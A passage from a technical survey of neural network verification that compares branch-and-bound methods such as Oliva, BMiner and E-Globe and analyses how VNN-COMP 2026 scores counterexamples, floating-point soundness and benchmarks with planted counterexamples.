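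Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 690 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds, again on eight processor cores. For each image, they looked for a radius at which the breadth-first verifier had to split at least once. More than half of its search trees had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems. The next table shows how many properties each method settled, based on a single run of the annealing version.

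| Network | Properties | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| CIFAR-10, Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |

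The greedy version had a median speed-up of 2.21 times over the breadth-first verifier. Its largest speed-up on a single property was 81 times, but on another property it took about 50 times as long.

On violated properties that both methods settled, the greedy version of Oliva had a median speed-up of about 2.5 times on Base and 3 times on Deep. On proved properties, both versions of Oliva generally took about as long as the baseline.

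Randomness helps because a new run explores the tree differently. Zhang and colleagues compared the annealing version of Oliva with ABONN on 34 violated properties. On many of those that took more than 300 seconds, repeated runs of Oliva found a counterexample and ABONN did not. In one case, ABONN failed even when they let it run past the time limit. But they ran Oliva five times on each property, so its total time could also be well over 1,000 seconds.

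The ASE tutorial *Order Leading Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies the same ordering to incremental verification, which reuses an earlier search when the network has changed only slightly.

### How much of the gain comes from order

As described, ABONN and the breadth-first verifier test only the inputs that the relaxation supplies, without running a gradient attack first. Of the baselines in the Oliva paper, only NeuralSAT is described as starting with an attack, a random one meant to catch easy violations. The greedy version of Oliva settled 226 properties that NeuralSAT did not, while NeuralSAT settled 30 that the greedy version did not.

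The selected properties may also include some with easy counterexamples. A property qualified if the breadth-first verifier had to split, even if PGD could have found a counterexample. A short PGD run might therefore have saved some of the same time that Oliva and ABONN saved on violated properties. A fairer test would use only properties on which a strong attack had already failed, as the tests of BaB-Attack did.

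The choice of baseline also matters. Both papers describe breadth-first search as the classic form of branch-and-bound, but Bunel and colleagues always chose the subproblem with the lowest lower bound. Greedy Oliva does the same when λ is 0, because its score then depends only on the bound.

Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on 25 properties of Wide. The average speed-up over breadth-first search stayed between 3.39 and 4.69 times and was highest at λ = 0.5, so Bunel and colleagues' rule alone would have given a speed-up of at least 3.39 times. The annealing version, which starts out nearly random, still settled 510 properties in total against 539 for the greedy version, which is another reason to doubt that the score adds much.

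On Base, the greedy version's median speed-up was 6.93 times overall, but only about 2.5 on violated properties and close to 1 on proved ones. Properties that the baseline never settled must account for much of the difference, and the paper does not report how many of these were violated. If most of them hold, which a later comparison suggests is possible, search order cannot explain why Oliva settled them.

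### BMiner: skipping steps along a branch

That comparison comes from *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their verifier, BMiner, computes fewer bounds along each branch of the tree. Lower bounds mostly rise as a branch gets deeper, so each branch of a successful proof has a point where the bound first stops being negative. Ordinary branch-and-bound computes a bound after every split until it reaches that point, while BMiner fixes several ReLUs at once without computing the bounds in between.

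Suppose the bound first becomes positive after 13 splits. Computing a bound after every split takes 14 bounds, including the one for the original problem. BMiner's exponential version tries depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The bound is negative at 8 and positive at 16, so it then tries 12, 14 and 13, for a total of nine bounds.

The other version, which Ren and colleagues call gradient-based, assumes the bound rises at a steady rate. If it is −2.6 for the original problem and −1.6 after five splits, it has risen by 0.2 per split and should reach 0 after 13 splits in total. BMiner jumps to that point and corrects the estimate if necessary.

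Skipping these steps doesn't weaken the proof, because at every split along the branch BMiner adds the part it did not follow to its list of open subproblems. Jumping too deep leaves more of these parts to examine, so BMiner looks for the earliest point where the bound is positive.

The method relies on bounds that rise fairly consistently. In α,β-CROWN's search trees, the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of branches for four of the networks, but along only 72% for the larger digit network. A drop in the bound can slow the search but does not affect the correctness of the proof.

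Ren and colleagues used 500 properties, 100 for each of the five networks in the tables above, with a limit of 1,000 seconds and eight processor cores. The gradient-based version cut average time by 17% to 30% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. The largest single reduction was 44.7%, but in the worst case the time rose by 16.7%. The exponential version saved about 4% on average. Most of the savings came from long branches, which have more steps to skip.

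Adding up the results for the five networks gives these totals:

| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, exponential | 366 | 8 |
| BMiner, gradient-based | 373 | 12 |

Here α,β-CROWN settled more properties than Oliva, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result. Oliva found far more counterexamples, but it also proved many more properties than it refuted (69 versus 10 on Base). If the properties in the Oliva paper were similar, most of the extra properties Oliva settled on Base in that paper were proved rather than refuted.

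Oliva found more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN, including 18 on Base and Deep, where α,β-CROWN found none. This would be strong evidence for Oliva's search order if α,β-CROWN had first tried PGD on the same properties, but Ren and colleagues do not say whether it did. Either PGD missed those 18 counterexamples or it was not run on those properties.

BMiner mainly helps finish proofs, and Ren and colleagues describe their approach as "certification-centric". Its gradient-based version found five more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN, three of them on the smaller digit network. In the published pseudocode, BMiner reports a violation only when the bound is still negative with every ReLU fixed, and it never runs the network on the relaxation's solution. BMiner chooses its jumps to find where the bound becomes positive, although jumping deeper could expose a counterexample sooner because the relaxation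 is tighter there.

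## E-Globe: tighter upper bounds from nonlinear programming

Most of the verifiers described so far stop once they have determined the sign of f*. E-Globe, which Li and colleagues presented in February 2026, is designed to find f* to within a chosen tolerance ε. It gets lower bounds from β-CROWN, the bound-propagation method that accounts for splits, and upper bounds from a nonlinear program, an optimisation problem whose constraints may include products of variables.

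When the upper and lower bounds are close, they show roughly by how much a property holds. In the running example with b = 0.7, a lower bound of 0.19 proves the property, and an upper bound of 0.2 places the minimum between the two. Li and colleagues call the distance from f* to 0 the safety margin. It is measured in units of the network's scores, not pixels. Rescaling the scores changes the margin without changing the network's decisions, so margins are better for comparing inputs to one network than for comparing networks.

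Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as formally incomplete. With ε = 0.01, for example, it may stop at bounds of −0.004 and 0.003, which leave the sign of f* unknown.

### Writing a ReLU as two numbers

For each unstable ReLU with input z, E-Globe introduces two numbers, p and q:

z = p − q

p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0

pq = 0

The ReLU's output is exactly p. Since the product is 0, at least one of p and q must be 0. If q = 0, then z = p, so z is not negative and the ReLU outputs z. If p = 0, then z = −q, so z is not positive and the ReLU outputs 0.

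The input of R3 in the running example is x − 0.5, which is −0.5 at x = 0. Many pairs satisfy p − q = −0.5, including p = 0.25 and q = 0.75. That pair gives the output of 0.25 that Ehlers's triangle allowed in the spurious solution. But the product pq is 0.1875, so the last condition excludes it. The only pair left is p = 0 and q = 0.5, which gives the real output.

Conditions of the form pq = 0 are complementarity constraints. They replace the 0/1 variables of the mixed-integer formulation, but the problem is still not convex, because the allowed pairs (p, q) form two half-lines that meet at a right angle and the points between them are not allowed. *(DNN)^2* (2026) also starts from these exact constraints but uses them to build relaxations, which give lower bounds.

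### Local minima still give valid bounds

Li and colleagues solve the nonlinear program with IPOPT, a general-purpose solver that improves a point step by step. It does not guarantee a global minimum. With b = 0.4, it could stop at x = 0 with a value of 0.4, as gradient descent does. That value is still a valid upper bound, because any point that satisfies all the constraints describes a real run of the network on an allowed input.

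*LEVIS* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, warns that standard solvers may also converge to a point from which f can still decrease. The top of the hump at x = 0.5 is a possible example. The slope is 1 on its left and −2 on its right, and some weighted average of the two is 0. This makes the point Clarke stationary, which is one of the conditions Li and colleagues expect solutions to satisfy when some ReLUs are exactly at their switching point. The value there, 0.9, is a valid but poor upper bound. To reduce the risk of stopping at such a point, *LEVIS* combines the nonlinear program with a reduced mixed-integer problem.

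### The tolerance on the product

The condition pq = 0 requires p or q to be zero, but IPOPT keeps both strictly positive while it converges. Li and colleagues therefore allow pq to be positive up to a tolerance between 10^−8 and 10^−5. They say this changes the upper bound by less than 10^−5.

The effect can be larger when a ReLU's input is close to 0. If z = 0, p and q are equal, and a tolerance of 10^−5 lets both rise to about 0.003. At x = 0.5 in the running example, R3 could then output 0.003 instead of 0, and its factor of −3 would make f too low by nearly 0.01. Even a tolerance of 10^−8 allows an error of 0.0003 in f. The solver's value could therefore be slightly below f*, or negative even though the property holds.

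The verifier can fix this with one forward pass. It moves the input back into the box if necessary, runs the real network on it and uses that output as the upper bound. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose team includes two of E-Globe's developers, state the principle in *GEAR*, a solver for general nonlinear problems. Branch-and-bound needs valid lower bounds and a feasibility check on each incumbent, but how it finds incumbents affects only its speed. E-Globe's published algorithm returns "Unsafe" when the solver's value is negative, without separately running the network.

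### Optimal for one activation pattern

If every unstable ReLU has exactly one of p and q above 0, the solution determines a complete activation pattern. With that pattern fixed, the problem is a linear program, and any local minimum of a linear program is global. Li and colleagues use this to show that, under a standard condition on the constraints, no other input with the same pattern gives a lower value of f.

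Other patterns may still contain lower values. If the allowed interval in the running example ran from 0.1 to 1, with b = 0.4, the solver could stop at x = 0.1, where R1 is on, the other two ReLUs are off and none is at its switching point. The output there, 0.5, is the lowest for that pattern, which covers inputs up to x = 0.5. But the network outputs −0.1 at x = 1, where R3 is on.

With the original interval, the result does not apply to the local minimum at x = 0, because R1 and R2 both have p = q = 0 there. In tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues found fewer than five such undecided ReLUs in most cases and never more than ten. They suggest this helps explain why their upper bounds are often close to f*. However, the result applies only when there are no undecided ReLUs, and they do not report how often there were none.

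### How the bounds work together

E-Globe combines the nonlinear program with branch-and-bound as follows:

1. α-CROWN computes limits on the ReLUs and a first lower bound. If this bound is above 0, the property holds.
2. IPOPT solves the nonlinear program for the whole allowed set. If the result is negative, E-Globe reports a counterexample.
3. E-Globe takes the subproblem with the lowest lower bound, splits one of its ReLUs and runs β-CROWN on both parts.
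4. From time to time, IPOPT solves the nonlinear program again for one of the new parts.
5. The search ends when the gap is at most ε, no subproblems remain or it reaches its iteration limit.

Solving the nonlinear program takes much longer than computing a lower bound, so Li and colleagues recommend running β-CROWN for about as long as one solve takes before starting the next solve.

Each later solve starts from the parent subproblem's solution, which is called a warm start. Fixing a ReLU as on sets q to 0, and fixing it as off sets p to 0. Either change affects only a small block of the equations inside IPOPT, so the old solution is usually close to the new one. Li and colleagues tested warm starts over five rounds of splitting on one representative case, and each solve was 2 to 5 times faster than one from scratch.

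In their general solver, Zhou and colleagues search with gradient-based updates, which are simpler than interior-point solves like IPOPT's. A graphics processor can run these updates for thousands of subproblems at once.

The best point found also influences which ReLU E-Globe splits next. It gives each part of a possible split the score

s + λ · m

Here, s is the score from De Palma and colleagues' filtered smart branching, and m is the share of unstable ReLUs whose fixed state matches the activation pattern of the best point. The constant λ sets the weight given to matches.

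Suppose the best point in the running example is x = 1, where R3 is on. The part with R3 fixed on then matches that point at one of the three unstable ReLUs, which adds about 0.03 to its score when λ = 0.1. If the best point were x = 0, the bonus would go to the part with R3 off, which contains no counterexample. Every split creates one part that matches the best point and one that does not, so the bonus alone cannot favour one ReLU over another. Presumably it gives more weight to the improvement in the matching part, but Li and colleagues do not explain how the two parts' scores are combined.

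Unlike BaB-Attack, E-Globe keeps both parts of every split, so a misleading pattern can waste time but cannot hide a counterexample.

### Errors in the printed algorithm

The algorithm as printed updates the global lower bound incorrectly. It takes the largest of the old bound and the bounds for the two new subproblems, but it should take the smallest lower bound among all open subproblems, since f* could lie in any of them.

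With b = 0.4, the mistake can make the algorithm declare a violated property safe. Suppose IPOPT stops at x = 0, so the upper bound is 0.4, and E-Globe then splits R3. The lower bounds are 0.4 for "off" and −0.1 for "on". Taking the larger one gives a global lower bound of 0.4, so the gap is 0 and the algorithm returns "Safe", although x = 1 is a counterexample. The correct global lower bound is the smaller one, −0.1.

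The line-by-line description in Li and colleagues' appendix refers to "all remaining subdomains", so the maximum may be only a misprint. They promise to release the code, which would show what the program does. No later version or published reply appears to correct the line.

The pruning rule causes another problem if the aim is to measure f*. The algorithm discards any part whose upper bound is below 0, even though f* may be in that part. It also discards parts whose lower bounds are above 0. That is enough for a proof, but it loses the information needed for the safety margin unless the program records those bounds. Bunel and colleagues' full algorithm avoids both problems by comparing each lower bound with the incumbent.

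### Comparison with PGD

Li and colleagues compared upper bounds on the first 100 CIFAR-10 cases, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. The distance in the table is the average difference between each method's upper bound and the reference value for f*, which came from the mixed-integer solver Gurobi.

| Radius | Method | Cases counted as having an upper bound | Average distance from f* |
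|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | PGD | 21% | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | E-Globe | 100% | 0.0005 |
| 0.03 | PGD | 42% | 0.204 |
| 0.03 | E-Globe | 100% | 0.003 |

The value of f at any allowed input is a valid upper bound, even if it is positive, so PGD always provides one. Li and colleagues mistakenly write that PGD gives no valid upper bound when it finds no counterexample, which explains its low percentages. These therefore seem to be PGD's success rates as an attack. It is also unclear whether PGD's average distances cover all 100 cases or only the successes.

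Li and colleagues do not report how many counterexamples E-Globe found that PGD missed, which would be the most useful figure for falsification. If PGD has already found a negative value, a lower one improves the estimate of f* but does not change the verdict.

PGD also ran for far less time. It took about 0.002 seconds on average, while E-Globe's nonlinear solve took up to about 30 seconds, long enough for about 15,000 PGD runs. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives PGD's number of steps or restarts or mentions an equal time limit. The comparison shows that E-Globe's upper bounds were much better than those from a very short attack, but not that nonlinear programming finds better bounds than PGD in the same amount of time.

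The result could change if the methods were given equal time. In Tong and colleagues' tests, a gradient search overtook more exact methods under the same time limit, though they did not test E-Globe's nonlinear program.

Some of the reference values may also be above f*, because many of the Gurobi runs reached their 2,500-second limit and returned the best point found so far. In those cases, the table does not show E-Globe's true error.

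### Larger errors on digit classifiers

Li and colleagues tested E-Globe on ten MNIST images, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. E-Globe's average distance from f* was 0.0004 at radius 0.01 and 0.43 at radius 0.1. At the larger radius, the distance averaged about 4% of the size of f*, and each solve took 1.4 seconds on average.

The MNIST tables compare these upper bounds with lower bounds from other methods. For example, α-CROWN's lower bound was 35.53 away from f* on average at radius 0.1. This shows that the relaxation was loose, but not that E-Globe is good at finding upper bounds, since even running the network on the original image would give one. The tables do not include a comparison with PGD, which would have been more informative.

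*Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025), by GAMS, a company that sells optimisation software, separately tests the same ReLU encoding. It compares a nonlinear solver, CONOPT, with a mixed-integer solver on 30 digit classifiers, which had one to five hidden layers of 10 to 60 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1. The median time was 0.227 seconds for CONOPT and 12.12 seconds for the mixed-integer solver, which reached the 4,000-second time limit on seven networks.

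The two solvers found the same margin on 12 networks. The nonlinear solver's margin was higher on 14 networks and lower on four. The mixed-integer solver ran out of time on all four of those, and on three of them only the nonlinear solver found a counterexample.

On the 26 networks where the mixed-integer solver did at least as well, the nonlinear solver's margin was too high by about 0.38 on average. Most of this came from one network with four layers of 40 ReLUs, where the nonlinear solver stopped at 5.49 although the mixed-integer solver found a counterexample at −1.96. Local minima were a problem even on the smallest network, which has ten ReLUs. The nonlinear solver returned 5.09 there, while the mixed-integer solver returned 3.89.

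For the worst case, it helped to have GAMS rerun the nonlinear solver from inputs spread evenly over the box. The second run found a counterexample and the fifth reached −1.96, all in under five seconds. E-Globe solves the nonlinear program only once before splitting, so it could miss a counterexample that runs from a few more starting points would have found.

### Full-system results on one hard case

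Li and colleagues tested the complete branch-and-bound system on a single instance, case 42, which took Gurobi more than 2,000 seconds. E-Globe found an upper bound close to f* in the early rounds, and the gap then shrank mainly because the lower bounds rose. At that stage, better upper bounds could do little more to narrow the gap, except by influencing the choice of splits.

On the same case, branching that favoured the best point's activation pattern raised the lower bound faster than ordinary filtered smart branching. The difference became clear after about 200 rounds, and λ = 0.1 worked best. Since Li and colleagues compared values of λ on only this case, the result may not carry over to others.

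E-Globe reports speed-ups of two to three orders of magnitude over mixed-integer solvers for values of ε from 0.01 to 1. The speed-up grew quickly as ε increased, but the larger values may be too coarse to be useful. E-Globe's absolute and relative errors on CIFAR-10 suggest that f* was typically around 0.5 away from 0, so a gap of 1 would often leave the sign of f* undecided.

A comparison with α,β-CROWN would show more directly whether E-Globe improves on current verifiers. Li and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as a baseline but include no results for it in their tables. They also do not report how many properties the complete E-Globe system settles on a standard benchmark.

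## The verification competition: how counterexamples are checked and scored

Many of the standard benchmarks for neural network verifiers come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists eight participating teams, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. The organisers run all the tools themselves and check each counterexample by running the network on it.

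### What a tool submits and what it earns

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property file defines a counterexample by specifying the allowed inputs and the outputs that would violate the property. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost, but each team can choose a machine with many processor cores or one with a graphics processor.

A tool that answers "violated" must submit the input it found. It can also submit the output it computed, but Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers ignore it. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the result against the property.

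The points are as follows:

- 10 for a correct proof or a valid counterexample
- 0 for "unknown", a crash or a timeout
- −150 for a wrong answer

Tools get no extra points for speed. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. If q is the probability that an answer is wrong and the organisers find out, the expected score for that answer is 10(1 − q) − 150q, or 10 − 160q, points. An uncertain answer is therefore worth giving only if q is below 1/16.

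NeuralSAT's results show how much the penalty for wrong answers can matter. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, it gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points. The organisers count negative totals as 0. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and 1,814.7 overall, just above the 1,813.6 that put PyRAT in third place.

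Scores stop at 0, so once a tool's points on a benchmark total less than 0, further mistakes there don't lower its score. Agate had 661 wrong answers on safeNLP and scored 0. Its developer attributes part of its poor performance to a late bug that made the submitted counterexamples invalid. Some of its "violated" verdicts may have been right but were penalized because they lacked a valid counterexample.

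### How much tolerance to allow

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount. As a result, one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In the running example with b = 0.50005, the minimum is 0.00005, at x = 1, so the property holds. If the rules allowed inputs to leave the interval by 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, where the formula gives −0.00015, and the counterexample would be accepted.

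In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input, so x = 1.0001 would now be invalid. They still allow an error of 0.0001 in the output. A counterexample earns 10 points even if it needs this tolerance to violate the property, but it refutes other tools' proofs only if the network's output violates the property exactly.

Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers and both earn points. In the example, a tool could submit x = 1, where f is 0.00005, and receive full points for "violated" even though the property holds. A tool that proved the property would also keep its points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise.

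### Why the sign of f can depend on the computer

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the computed value of f may have the wrong sign when the true value is close to 0. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and evaluates the running example with b = 0.4 at x = 0.951. The exact calculation is

0.4 + 0.951 − 3 × 0.451 = 1.351 − 1.353 = −0.002

so x is a counterexample. But the computer rounds 1.353 to 1.35. If it subtracts this from 0.4 and then adds 0.951, the result is 0.001, which is positive. If it adds 0.4 and 0.951 first, it rounds that sum to 1.35 as well, and the result is 0. With four digits, it would get −0.002 in either order.

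The error can also make the computer report a false counterexample. At x = 0.949, f is exactly 0.002, but subtracting first gives −0.001.

Computers keep about seven significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic and about 16 in 64-bit, so each rounding error is small. But a large network adds up thousands of terms, and different programs may add them in different orders, which can change the result. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the organisers' check does not always give the exact sign of f. Using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime makes the check repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the program computes the output.

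Rounding is more dangerous in a proof than in a counterexample, because nobody can check a proof by running the network once. If rounding raises a lower bound from −0.002 to 0.001, the verifier declares the property proved even though it may be violated. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs close to the limit of what a complete verifier had proved, and found some that the network misclassified despite the proof.

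Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks to cause such errors. They used numbers of very different sizes, so that rounding removed the small terms, much as it removed the 0.003 from 1.353 above. MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, then wrongly reported that a network was robust. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but it does not make a verifier's arithmetic sound in general.

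A verifier can avoid false proofs by always rounding in the safe direction. To get a lower bound in the example at x = 0.951, it would round 1.353 up to 1.36, because it subtracts that term. The result is −0.009, which is looser than −0.002 but still valid. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but only on a CPU. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and the 64-bit option makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't rule them out.

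### Results on violated instances in 2026

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 1,182 and proved 1,982, but did not correctly answer the other 209 (6.2%). Other tools received credit for many of these, including 77 that the verifier ACT solved on one benchmark, but Ladner and colleagues do not report how many instances no tool solved.

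The next table compares the seven tools that found the most counterexamples. The third column leaves out safeNLP, which supplied more than half of the winner's counterexamples.

| Tool | Counterexamples | Counterexamples outside safeNLP | Proofs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 520 | 1,982 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,161 | 499 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 433 | 1,586 | 0 |
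| n2v | 1,045 | 401 | 632 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,022 | 363 | 1,026 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 345 | 544 | 14 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 425 | 1,639 | 94 |

The tools differ much more in how many properties they prove than in how many counterexamples they find. Some of these differences arise because not every tool could run on every benchmark.

SuperSimple gives the best indication of how many counterexamples a verifier can find before it starts branching. It is a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD and then tries bound propagation, without splitting the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

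SuperSimple has no results for six benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN found 95 counterexamples. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. A benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples accounts for 45 of the difference of 80, one made of logic puzzles for 16, and a power-grid benchmark for six. The proposers of the power-grid benchmark had chosen properties that a simple PGD attack could not break. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, a set of photograph classifiers, both tools found 33 counterexamples. So although branching was essential for many proofs, PGD alone found most of the counterexamples on ordinary benchmarks.

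The Relusplitter benchmark separates finding counterexamples from proving properties especially clearly. Its proposers rewrite a network to make more ReLUs unstable without changing the function it computes. This makes proofs harder but should make little difference to an attack, since the inputs, outputs and gradients stay the same. SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples the best tools found, but proved only 28 of the 96 properties they proved.

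The type of attack matters when there are many inputs. NNV begins by sampling inputs, while n2v, its successor from the same university, uses PGD. NNV found 12 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 10 on TinyImageNet, compared with 32 and 35 for n2v. On the aircraft networks, which have only five inputs, NNV did better, with 47 against 38. (NNV can also construct counterexamples through its exact analysis, so sampling may not have found all 47.)

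Most of α,β-CROWN's lead over vibecheck in counterexamples comes from a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 36, vibecheck 22, PyRAT one, and the other tools none. These classifiers round many of their internal values to −1 or 1, which makes the ordinary gradient zero almost everywhere, a form of gradient masking.

Vibecheck was the only tool to settle one especially hard image-classification instance, finding a counterexample in 4.2 seconds. Its developers built it over two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and its 1,947 proofs depend on the tool's code being correct.

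### Network size and difficulty

The networks range from about a hundred parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change.

The two vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, but transformers combine their inputs through products and other nonlinear functions that are difficult to bound. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances without a correct answer. Of these, 77 were among the 200 transformer instances, more than on any other benchmark, and 40 were on the CIFAR-100 networks, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

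### Counterexamples as a check on proofs

The organisers usually don't know in advance whether a property holds. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organisers check the counterexample. If it is valid without any tolerance, the tool that reported the proof loses 150 points. Searching for counterexamples therefore also tests whether other tools' proofs are correct.

If no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers accept a claimed proof without further evidence. For example, they credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, including all 59 on one benchmark, and recorded only two wrong answers. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On an image-generation benchmark, it still received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other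 tool.

The 204 credited answers may well all be correct, since a thorough search on a network with few inputs is often right. But SobolBox has not proved them, and the scoring does not separate good guesses from proofs.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, and α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, but this only weakly supports ACT's claims because the benchmark's proposers had already removed most images for which PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, could find one. If someone found valid counterexamples to 13 of ACT's claimed proofs, its points on the benchmark would fall from 2,000 to −80.

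*SoundnessBench* recounts that Marabou claimed to have proved every property of the vision transformers in the 2023 competition. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. This precedent is a reason for caution, but it does not mean that ACT made a similar mistake. ACT checks sample runs of the network against its computed bounds, which can detect some errors.

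### Training a network to hide a counterexample

*SoundnessBench* avoids this uncertainty by planting counterexamples in its networks. Its 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples in total, which exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

Planting a counterexample starts with choosing a random input in the box around an image x₀ and a random wrong class. Every pixel must change by at least a set fraction of ε, which keeps the planted input away from x₀. The network is then trained with two objectives.

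The first objective makes the network choose the wrong class at the planted input. If s_y is the score of the correct class there and s_t is the score of the chosen wrong class, the loss is

max(0, s_y − s_t + λ)

With λ = 0.1, for example, the loss falls to 0 once the wrong class leads by 0.1. (The printed formula uses the correct class's score at x₀, presumably by mistake, since both scores must be compared at the same input to identify a counterexample.) Training with ordinary cross-entropy would keep increasing the lead, and the developers found that a large lead made the planted input easier for attacks to find.

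The second objective is adversarial training, which removes the counterexamples that attacks find. This conflicts with the first objective, which requires a mistake inside the same box. Training against a new attack could also undo the network's resistance to earlier ones, so the developers keep the attacked images from several recent rounds of training and use them together.

After training, they run a stronger attack and discard every case where it succeeds. They also discard cases where the planted input did not become a counterexample. The benchmark includes images with no planted input, so a verifier's developers cannot assume that every property is false.

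The 2026 competition used a version with 60 instances and two networks:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's PGD attack found none of the counterexamples, while n2v, which also uses PGD, found 14. One version of an attack may therefore find counterexamples that another misses. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck found many more, but the published results do not show whether they used branching or a better attack. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which could have given the verifier an advantage, but it finished behind vibecheck, with 440 points to 530, because of its single wrong answer.

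SAT ReLU is another benchmark with known answers, but they come from logic instead of training. Its proposer generated 100 3-SAT problems, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a network, much as Katz and colleagues did in their complexity proof. One output is at least 1 if every clause is true. A second output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out solutions that use "half-true" variables. A counterexample exists exactly when the original problem has a solution, so the benchmark can catch both false proofs and false claims of violation. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly.

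Passing these tests does not show that a verifier is correct on other networks, because the tests can only expose bugs that their own instances trigger. Some verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, but *SoundnessBench* notes that such methods are specific to particular verifiers and cannot test most others. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.
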